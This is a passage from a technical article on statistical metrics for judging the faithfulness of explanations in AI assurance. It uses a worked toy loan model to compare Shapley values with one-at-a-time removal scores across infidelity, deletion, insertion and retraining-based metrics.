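# Statistical Metrics for Explainability and Interpretability in AI Assurance

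## Explanations, their properties, and what assurance asks for

Explainability metrics are numbers that researchers and auditors compute to judge how good an explanation of an AI system's output is. They matter because people use explanations as evidence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis on learning that it rested on tissue she identifies as cancerous. Similarly, a bank that can see which facts about an applicant led to a refusal can hope to check that sex or race was not among them. Such checks are part of assurance, the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system meets stated requirements. If the explanation is wrong, that confidence is misplaced, so somebody has to measure the explanation as well as the system.

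Testing a system directly would be simpler than explaining it, but it is not always possible. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that engineers may be unable to list every test a semi-autonomous car needs, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. The usual fallback is to have the system explain its reasoning so that people can check whether it is sound. Some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, run without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this acceptable where errors have minor consequences or where long use has shown that the system works.

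### Models and explanations

A model, in machine learning, is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes an input made up of features, such as a patient's age and existing conditions, and returns an output, such as a predicted risk of death. Real models can have millions of adjustable numbers inside them. A toy loan model is small enough to work through by hand. It has three features, each either 0 or 1, for whether the applicant has a salary, whether she has savings, and whether she has a good repayment record. Its score is

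s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(salary, savings) + 0.3·record

The maximum means that the applicant needs some source of money, and that having two sources raises the score no more than having one. An applicant with all three features scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.0. An applicant with none scores 0.1.

An explanation is a statement about why a model gave an output. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its importance to one output, so for the applicant above it would be a list of three numbers. A rationale names a set of features as important ("savings and record", say) without giving numbers. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the features with the highest values. An explanation can also be a rule, a piece of text, or a description of which internal parts of a network produced the output.

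Authors define interpretability and explainability differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly, as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, tie it to the model alone, as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure. Haufe and colleagues report a common division in which "interpretable AI" covers models simple enough to understand as they stand, such as decision trees, and "explainable AI" covers methods applied afterwards to any kind of model. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) mentions many other ways to distinguish the two terms.

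For assurance, it helps to distinguish interpretability from explainability by where the understanding comes from. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from the model itself. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for the model's outputs to a person, usually through a separate explanation. The loan model is interpretable because its whole formula fits on one line. A separate explanation can misdescribe the model, a risk that reading the formula avoids.

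### Two attributions for one loan score

One way to measure how much each feature mattered to the applicant's score of 1.0 is to remove the features one at a time and see how far the score falls. The model always requires three inputs, so removing a feature means replacing its value with a substitute, called the baseline value. For this model, 0 is the natural choice. Setting only salary to 0 leaves the score at 1.0, because savings still hold the maximum at 1. Setting only savings to 0 also leaves the score at 1.0, because salary still holds the maximum at 1. Setting only record to 0 lowers the score to 0.7. The one-at-a-time removal scores for salary, savings and record are therefore (0, 0, 0.3).

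A reader of that attribution would conclude that neither salary nor savings counted, although an applicant with a good record and no money would score only 0.4. Shapley values divide the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in a 1953 paper on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common measure of feature importance. Here the features are the players and the score is the proceeds. The calculation starts from the baseline applicant, who has nothing, and adds the real applicant's features one by one. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when it is added. That credit depends on the order in which features are added, so the calculation averages it over every possible order.

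| Order of entry | Salary adds | Savings add | Record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary, savings, record | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| salary, record, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| record, salary, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| savings, salary, record | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| savings, record, salary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| record, savings, salary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Whichever source of money enters first gets the whole 0.6, and each enters first in half the orders, so the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

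The general formula does the same thing without listing orders. Write v(S) for the model's score when the features in a set S take the applicant's values and all the others take their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. For salary there are four such sets. The empty set has weight 1/3 and the set {record} has weight 1/6, and in both cases adding salary raises the score by 0.6. The sets {savings} (weight 1/6) and {savings, record} (weight 1/3) leave nothing for salary to add. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, as in the table.

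Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because d features make 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features, although a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees. For other models, practitioners often average over a random sample of orders, which gives an estimate with sampling error.

Shapley values are appealing because of what they guarantee. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that rebuild the output as a starting value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's number must not fall. On the loan model, the Shapley values add up to the applicant's full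 score (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0), while the removal scores reach only 0.4 and leave 0.6 unexplained.

The removal scores are still correct. They measure exactly how much the applicant's score would fall if she lost one of these advantages and kept the rest, which she might well want to know. The Shapley values instead divide among her advantages the 0.9 by which she outscores someone with none of them. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since each is right relative to its own assumptions. The baseline is one of those assumptions. If the comparison is with an applicant who has savings but neither a salary nor a good record, and who scores 0.7, the Shapley values become (0, 0, 0.3), the same as the removal scores, with no change in the model or in the applicant.

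The choice also affects loan applicants. US law requires a creditor that refuses a loan to state its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that selects those reasons by Shapley values. In the paper's worked example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the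 notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

One-at-a-time replacement would catch that error. It fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, as happened with salary and savings. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice sometimes counts against the Shapley ranking, but they don't supply a rule to replace it. Their conclusion seems right, and it means a lender has to argue for its choice of attribution method.

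### Properties and the metrics that measure them

A property is a quality that people want an explanation to have. A metric is a computed number meant to measure a property. Four properties come up again and again:

- Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does.
- Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or an equally good model changes.
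- Simplicity is how little a person has to take in to read the explanation.
- Human understanding is how well the explanation enables people to grasp what the model does and to predict what it will do next.

An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. If a lender told every applicant that their repayment record mattered most, the explanation would be perfectly stable, simple and easy to understand, but it would be false for anyone who had a salary and no repayment record.

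Faithfulness is also limited because it concerns only the model, not the world. According to a faithful explanation of the loan model, a salary would raise the score of an applicant with no money by 0.6. This would not imply that a salary makes her more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues specifically warn against this inference, because a change can alter a model's output without affecting the outcome the model predicts.

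To turn a property such as "accurately represents what the model does" into a metric, someone has to decide which inputs to compare, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine many comparisons into one number. People can reasonably make different choices, and the resulting metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

A metric, like any measuring instrument, can be judged by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent its results are under similar conditions, and validity is how well it measures the property its users take it to measure. Counting the words in an explanation is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that evidence that a metric measures something consistently does not establish that it measures the right thing.

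Validity is hard to check because the correct explanation is usually unknown. A lender can test a model's accuracy by waiting to see who repays, but no comparable record exists of why a large network gave an applicant her score. Haufe and colleagues think the difficulty begins with methods whose inventors never stated what problem they were solving. Their example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input. Its inventors did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. The loan model gives this view some support, because two sensible attributions disagree about salary even though the model's formula is fully known.

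### Evaluation by computation, by lay people and by experts

The strength of the evidence a score provides also depends on who or what judged the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, ranging from general ones that require few resources to specific ones that require many.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a computed proxy for the quality of the explanation. For example, an evaluator can use the depth of a decision tree, assuming that people follow shallow trees more easily than deep ones. Metrics that score faithfulness or stability from the model's outputs alone are also functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

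Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified version of the task. Experimenters may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. They may give participants an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They may also ask what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Lay participants cost less than specialists and are easier to find, and experimenters can control conditions such as time pressure.

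In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the system. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, gives the example of software that marks fractures on X-rays. Radiologists would test the product itself, and a good benchmark would be how well a human could explain the same decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success at this level as strong evidence because the evaluation tests the system for its intended purpose.

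They also recommend choosing the level of evaluation that matches the claim. Measuring a tree's depth supports a claim about the tree, but a claim that explanations help radiologists catch fractures they would have missed must be tested with radiologists. Ward cautions that these evaluations can show that explanations convince and satisfy their users, but an explanation can do both while misdescribing the system. Faithfulness therefore needs separate evidence, which matters a good deal for safety.

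### What assurance asks of a number

In *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) reviewed work going back to 1985 and found the terminology inconsistent. They defined AI assurance as a process, applied at every stage of a system's engineering, that ensures the system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy and "explainable to a layman", and that the system is ethical in its context, unbiased in its learning and fair to its users. Under this definition, an assurer has to establish explainability and can also use it to establish the other properties. Batarseh and colleagues also judge the system as a whole, where the decision or action happens. For a lender, that would include the letter the applicant receives as well as the model behind it.

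The definition is deliberately generic and does not tell an assurer when the evidence is sufficient. Safety engineers use a stricter one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. The claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of some property and on the uncertainty about whether the value falls within them, and a score on its own sets neither.

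The claim also has to be specific. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, it should identify the versions of the system and the model, the range of tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that claims and evidence give only an appearance of assurance without an argument that connects them by explaining why results from particular test conditions hold for the system in actual use.

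A research comparison needs less than an assurance claim does. A researcher can show that one explanation method beats another by reporting a higher average score across some standard datasets. An assurance claim for a lender might instead be that, when version 4 of the loan model is used on first-time applicants for personal loans, at least 95 per cent of refusal letters name the factor whose correction would most raise the applicant's score, with a chance of under 5 per cent that the true rate is lower. An average over other people's datasets is little evidence for that claim. The stated uncertainty has to account for the limited number of letters the auditor checked and for any approximation in the attributions. Before anyone computes anything, the lender must also have decided that the letter should report the most useful correction and not the largest Shapley share.

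## Measuring faithfulness by removing features

Because there is no record of the correct explanation, evaluators usually test faithfulness by altering the features that an explanation calls important and observing how the output changes. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) assume that altering an important feature should change the prediction, and that the size of the change reflects the quality of the explanation. They scored their own attribution method this way on diabetes and heart disease data, and concluded that it was more faithful than established methods.

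Such tests work without access to the model's internals, but they require an argument linking a change in the output to whether an explanation is correct.

### The argument from removal

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a feature matters to an output, removing it changes the output.
2. The operation that the metric performs really removes the feature.
3. Therefore the size of the change shows whether the explanation was right about the feature.

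Removing an important feature does not always change a model's output. The loan model uses salary, yet removing salary from the applicant with all three features leaves her score unchanged, as does removing only her savings. One could argue that salary does not matter to this particular score, but the same argument would apply to savings, and removing both lowers the score by 0.6.

Whether the operation removes the feature depends on the baseline value. Zero works for a yes-or-no feature such as salary, but it is less obvious what value would represent an absent age or income. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists several proposals, including a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero and the average of the training data. If an applicant's income is average, replacing it with the average changes nothing, and income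 gets no credit however heavily the model relies on it. Removal can also create unfamiliar inputs, on which the output may change for reasons unrelated to the feature's importance.

The conclusion also assumes that the explanation made a definite claim about the change. Shanklin and colleagues point out that explanations usually don't. A reader can take the rationale {salary} to mean that the score depends on salary, or that salary is enough to support the score. An attribution might predict how far the score will move, or only rank the features. Shanklin and colleagues sort the existing metrics into three families, which correspond roughly to these readings. The first tests whether the attributions match the observed changes in the score, the second whether removing the named features lowers the score, and the third whether the named features suffice on their own.

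The formulas below reuse v(S), the model's score when only the features in S keep the applicant's values. N stands for the set of all features, and N∖S for every feature except those in S. The drop in the score on removing S is then

Δ(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

### Comparing predicted and observed changes

If an attribution is a forecast, an evaluator can add up the numbers for the removed features and compare the sum with the actual drop. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a metric called infidelity:

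INFD = E[ ( I·φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

Here x is the input, s is the model's score and φ is the attribution. I lists the amount to subtract from each feature, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses, and E is the average over the draws. The term I·φ multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted and adds up the results. A lower value is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

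The multiplication can give the wrong predicted drop when features have units. Suppose an attribution assigns a total of 0.3 to an income of 40,000, and the baseline income is 0. The formula then gives a predicted drop of 12,000, unless the evaluator first divides the 0.3 by 40,000 to get the attribution per unit of income. The loan model avoids this problem because every removal subtracts exactly 1, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions. The table compares the applicant's one-at-a-time scores, (0, 0, 0.3), with her Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

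| Removed | Observed drop | Predicted, one-at-a-time | Squared error | Predicted, Shapley | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| record | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| salary, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 |
| salary, record | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| savings, record | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0 |

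Over the three single removals, the one-at-a-time scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. Over all seven removals, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, at 0.36/7 = 0.051 compared with 0.72/7 = 0.103 for the one-at-a-time scores.

Yeh and colleagues proved results that explain the reversal. One-at-a-time scores have the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time. Shapley values have the lowest infidelity under a different set of weights on the removals. With three features, those weights are equal for the six partial removals and infinitely large for the removal of everything, which forces the attributions to add up to the full drop of 0.9. With equal weights on all seven removals, the attributions don't have to add up to 0.9, so the Shapley values are not the best possible, though they still have lower infidelity than the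 one-at-a-time scores. The best attribution is (0.225, 0.225, 0.225), which has an infidelity of 0.032 and adds up to only 0.675.

The evaluator's choice of removals therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best. If the evaluator makes very small changes to the input instead of removing features, the optimal attribution approaches the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Sarpong and Commey say that different distributions of changes yield different metrics. An infidelity score is hard to interpret if it is reported without the distribution used to compute it.

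Faithfulness correlation, as Bhatt and colleagues define it, relaxes the demand that the numbers match. The evaluator fixes a subset size n, removes random subsets of that size, and computes the correlation between the predicted and observed drops:

FC = corr( Σφᵢ over i in S, Δ(S) ), for subsets S with |S| = n

For the one-at-a-time scores and n = 1, the predicted and observed drops are both (0, 0, 0.3), so the correlation is +1. For n = 2, the predicted drop is 0 for the pair of salary and savings and 0.3 for each of the other two pairs, while the observed drops are 0.6 and 0.3. The correlation is −1, so the same attribution of the same output gets the best possible score with n = 1 and the worst with n = 2.

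The Shapley values receive no score because their sums are 0.3 for every single feature and 0.6 for every pair, and a correlation is undefined when one quantity never varies. Pooling all seven removals would depart from the definition but would give both attributions a score, 0.88 for Shapley and 0.42 for one-at-a-time.

Correlation also ignores scale. An attribution of (0, 0, 30) would still get a correlation of +1 when features are removed one at a time, although its infidelity would be about 294. Realistic cases also involve sampling error, because thirty features have about 30 million subsets of size ten. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be inaccurate because it uses only a sample of the subsets.

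### Removing the named features

A rationale contains no numbers to compare with the drop, so the remaining metrics look at the score alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the evaluator removes the rationale R:

COMP(R) = Δ(R)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, on the view that the output should depend on the features the explanation names. Researchers developed the metric for text, where removing features means deleting words. For the loan applicant, {record} has a comprehensiveness of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and {salary} has a comprehensiveness of 0.

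Other metrics test a whole ranking. Write Sₖ for the k features with the highest attributions. The area over the perturbation curve, usually shortened to AOPC, is the average drop as the evaluator removes more and more features, up to some number L:

AOPC = [ Δ(S₀) + Δ(S₁) + … + Δ(S_L) ] / (L + 1)

The original form applies to images, and its features are square regions. The evaluator replaces the pixels in each removed region with random values and averages over the replacements. The deletion curve plots the remaining score v(N∖Sₖ) against the share of features removed, and the metric is the area under this curve. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area is better.

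The prediction gap on important features (PGI) uses random noise instead of a baseline value:

PGIₖ = E| s(x) − s(x′) |, where x′ is x with noise added to the features in Sₖ

The reported figure is the area under PGIₖ as k varies, and higher is better. If removing a feature raises the score, its comprehensiveness is negative, but a change of the same size under noise adds to PGI because PGI uses the absolute value.

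### Keeping only the named features

Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when the model receives the rationale and nothing else:

SUFF(R) = v(N) − v(R)

Lower sufficiency scores are better, despite the name. If both metrics use the same baseline, the sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of everything outside it. The two metrics can still rank rationales in opposite orders, as in the loan example.

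| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {salary} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {savings} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {record} | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {salary, savings} | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {salary, record} | 0.3 | 0 |
| {savings, record} | 0.3 | 0 |

Among single features, {record} ranks first on comprehensiveness, while {salary} ranks first on sufficiency because a salary alone gives a score of 0.7 and a good record alone gives only 0.4. The two metrics also disagree about pairs. Removing both sources of money lowers the score most, but the smallest set that preserves the full score is one source of money and the record.

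The insertion curve applies sufficiency to a ranking. The evaluator starts from the baseline (for images, a blurred copy), restores features in order of importance, and measures the area under v(Sₖ), where a larger area is better. In the loan example, salary and savings are interchangeable, which leaves three distinct feature orders.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
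|---|---|---|---|---|
| record, salary, savings | 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| salary, savings, record | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| salary, record, savings | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.75 |

The order salary, record, savings is the worst of the three on deletion and the best on insertion. It is also the worst on AOPC, scoring 0.3 while the other two score 0.375. All three features have the same Shapley value, so the Shapley attribution gets 0.65 or 0.75 depending on the rule for breaking ties (alphabetical order, say).

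The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) has the same formula as PGI, but the evaluator adds the noise to the features outside Sₖ. Lower is better, since changing features that the explanation left out should not change the output. For the loan model, the noise could set each perturbed feature to 0 with probability q. When record is the top feature, the score changes only if salary and savings both drop, so PGU is 0.6q². When salary is the top feature, the score changes only if record drops, so PGU is 0.3q. The strength of the noise can therefore reverse the ranking, since PGU is lower for {record} when q is below 0.5 and lower for {salary} when q is above 0.5.

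### The common form

Shanklin and colleagues show that all these metrics are built from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Judgement of each | Combination | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes from a chosen distribution | squared gap between predicted and observed drop | mean | lower |
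| Faithfulness correlation | random subsets of one size set to baseline | predicted drop paired with observed drop | correlation | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | drop | single value | higher |
| AOPC | top features removed in growing numbers | drop | mean | higher |
| Deletion curve | top features removed in growing numbers | remaining score | area | lower |
| PGI | noise on top features | absolute change | mean, then area | higher |
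| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | drop | single value | lower |
| Insertion curve | top features restored in growing numbers | score reached | area | higher |
| PGU | noise on all other features | absolute change | mean, then area | lower |

The common form makes it easier to see how two metrics differ. Comprehensiveness and AOPC score each response the same way and differ only in how many inputs they involve. PGI and PGU differ in which features receive noise and in whether a higher or lower score is better. When someone quotes a faithfulness score, an auditor can use the columns as a list of settings to ask for, along with the baseline value. Metrics that retrain the model after removing features do not fit the form, because they change the model as well as the input.

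### Redundant features

The maximum in the formula causes every reversal in the loan example because it lets salary and savings substitute for each other. No list of three numbers can predict both a drop of 0 when either is removed alone and a drop of 0.6 when both are removed.

The metrics agree when the model no longer uses savings, which shows that redundancy caused the disagreement. With s = 0.1 + 0.6·salary + 0.3·record, the one-at-a-time scores and the Shapley values are both (0.6, 0, 0.3). Their infidelity is 0 for any choice of removals, and their correlation is +1 for single features and for pairs. The rationale {salary} now scores better than {record} on both comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.3) and sufficiency (0.3 against 0.6, where lower is better). The same holds for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Sufficiency is then the total drop minus comprehensiveness,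 so the two rank rationales in the same order.

Redundancy is one of several ways a model can be non-additive. If the lender required both a salary and savings, with a minimum in place of the maximum, {salary} would score better on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.3) and {record} would score better on sufficiency (a loss of 0.6 against 0.9). Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model and compared three attributions, a different one of which scores best on each of infidelity over single removals, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. That model also has redundant features. Removing the third and fourth features separately lowers a score of 20 by 2 and by 1, but removing them together lowers it by 19.

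Experiments on trained models show milder versions of the effect. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, describes a synthetic test in which two features are equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target. Removing the features one at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value, averaged over ten random seeds. In the loan model, that share is zero. The noise probably explains the difference, because two imperfect copies together carry more information than either alone.

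The same paper reports deletion tests on real data. On redundant series from the Jena dataset, performance kept falling when the researchers deleted data in a Shapley-based order, but levelled off when they followed one-at-a-time scores. The loan model's deletion scores level off similarly, at 0.7, when record is deleted first and one source of money second. On another dataset, where a single feature dominated and redundancy was rare, all the methods nearly tied. A deletion test may therefore distinguish between attribution methods mainly where features overlap, which is also where the metrics are most likely to conflict.

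Features often overlap, which *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) attributes to duplicated sensors, features that engineers derive from one another, and ordinary correlation. The paper argues that a reliable method should give interchangeable importance to features that carry the same information. This is reasonable if the explanation is about the data, but less so if it is about the model. A model may use only one of two identical columns, and a faithful attribution would then credit only that one. Correlated columns produce the reversals described here only if the model combines them in a way that lets one substitute for the other.

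A practical remedy is to remove related features together. If the lender treats salary and savings as one feature, "has money", removing it lowers the score by 0.6, removing the record lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.9. The separate drops now add up to the combined drop, both attributions become (0.6, 0.3), and money matters more than the record on all the metrics. Yeh and colleagues do something similar for images. They argue that deleting scattered pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they remove square patches instead. The drawback of grouping is that the explanation no longer distinguishes between the features in a group. An applicant couldn't learn from the attribution for "has money" whether losing her job would hurt her score. Somebody also has to choose the groups, which is harder with hundreds of features than with three.

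### A benchmark on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied two removal metrics to the kind of data that lenders use. They trained three types of model (logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble) on each of 32 datasets. Where possible, they selected five examples per class that all three models had classified correctly and five that all three had got wrong. They explained the predictions for these examples with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of removals. Feature Ablation removes one feature at a time, using the feature's average as the baseline.

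One of their metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, perturbs features and measures how well the resulting changes in the prediction match the attributions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other, Selectivity, replaces features with a baseline in order of importance, like a deletion curve, and runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. Pereira and colleagues grouped the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of classification performance. The averages below are for correctly classified examples in the band with the most results, where F1 was between 70 and 75 per cent. The paper inverts the sign of Faithfulness Estimate, but the averages here use the usual sign, so higher is better.

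| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

The pattern holds across the bands, with average Faithfulness Estimates from 0.79 to 0.99 for Feature Ablation, from 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and from −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. On Selectivity, Feature Ablation had the best average in nine of the ten bands for correctly classified examples, but the gap between the best and worst methods never exceeded about 0.04.

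Pereira and colleagues suggest that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the metric perturb features in the same way. Yeh and colleagues' result on single removals supports this explanation. An attribution made by removing features one at a time will score well on a test that does much the same thing, even if it misses how features act in combination. An assurer should therefore give little weight to a high score when the explanation and the metric use the same kind of removal. Pereira and colleagues consider Selectivity a fairer basis for comparing Feature Ablation with the other two methods, and all three perform similarly on it.

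LIME's low scores may also partly reflect a mismatch between the explanation and the metric, and not a failure to describe the model near the input. LIME was fitted to small changes in a narrow neighbourhood around the input, whereas the metric replaces feature values with a baseline. The paper concludes that LIME is unreliable with the settings tested, and mentions that it is sensitive to the size of the neighbourhood.

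The benchmark's data preparation may have introduced redundancy as well. On average, 37 per cent of the features in the datasets were categories, such as type of employment, and the benchmark converted each category into a set of yes-or-no columns. These columns overlap, because knowing all but one usually reveals the last. If a model uses several columns from the same set, removing one can leave much of the information in place, and Feature Ablation would then understate how much the category matters.

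## Unfamiliar inputs and the retraining remedy

A removal test assumes that the operation takes away the feature and changes nothing else. The loan model meets this assumption easily, because its formula gives a sensible score for every combination of zeros and ones. A model that has learned from data is only likely to give sensible outputs for inputs like those in its training data. Suppose all of a lender's past applicants had either both a salary and savings or neither. Three formulas then fit the data equally well:

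- s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(salary, savings) + 0.3·record
- s = 0.1 + 0.6·salary + 0.3·record
- s = 0.1 + 0.6·min(salary, savings) + 0.3·record

For each past applicant, the three formulas give the same score. But if an evaluator sets salary to 0 for an applicant with all three features, the formula with the maximum still gives 1.0 while the other two give 0.4, and no one can tell from the training data which is right.

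Sarpong and Commey regard a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation, not interpretation. That seems too strong for the formula that uses salary alone, where the drop of 0.6 correctly shows that the model relies on salary. The problem is more serious with images. If an evaluator greys out part of a photograph, the model may react to the edges of the grey patch instead of the missing content, and that reaction improves the explanation's score.

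### The choice of replacement value

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compare three common replacements for a pixel. Using the dataset's average colour hardly changes a pixel that is already close to that colour. Random values destroy more information, but both replacements tend to introduce sharp detail that natural images lack. Blurring avoids this but may leave some of the original information. As a precaution, Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15 per cent of the pixels in their deletion tests.

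Blurring doesn't guarantee a familiar image either. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which ran deletion tests with both black and blurred pixels, cautions that blurring changes the data distribution. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tracked how unfamiliar an image became to a classifier as each of eleven baselines gradually replaced it, and found that some baselines made the image much more unfamiliar than others did.

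The effect on scores can be large. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) removed the top-ranked pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and filled the gaps in three ways. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, used without retraining, which scored 84.5 per cent on intact images. The rankings come from smoothed versions of two gradient-based attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Lower accuracy gives the explanation a better score.

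| Replacement | Integrated Gradients, 50% removed | Guided Backpropagation, 50% removed | Integrated Gradients, 90% removed | Guided Backpropagation, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.7 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 44.4 |
| Noisy blend of neighbouring pixels | 45.6 | 64.8 | 24.6 | 32.6 |
| Pixels from a generative model | 66.6 | 69.6 | 25.5 | 21.1 |

Integrated Gradients leads by 34 points when half the pixels are replaced with the average colour, but by only 3 when a generative model fills them in. When the generative model fills in 90 per cent of the pixels, Integrated Gradients falls behind. The model and the explanations are the same in every case, so a deletion score means little unless the evaluator reports how the pixels were replaced.

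An attribution method can also exploit the weakness. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for documenting metrics, including how a method could score well without being more faithful. For the deletion curve, they describe a method that picks features whose masking makes the input look unnatural, which alone lowers the model's confidence. Insertion has a similar weakness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimised attribution maps directly for the insertion score, reports that black inputs with no content can be enough to produce high confidence.

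### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that the model has never seen images with missing pixels, one remedy is to train a model on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
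3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger loss of accuracy means a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels, because two training runs never give quite the same network.

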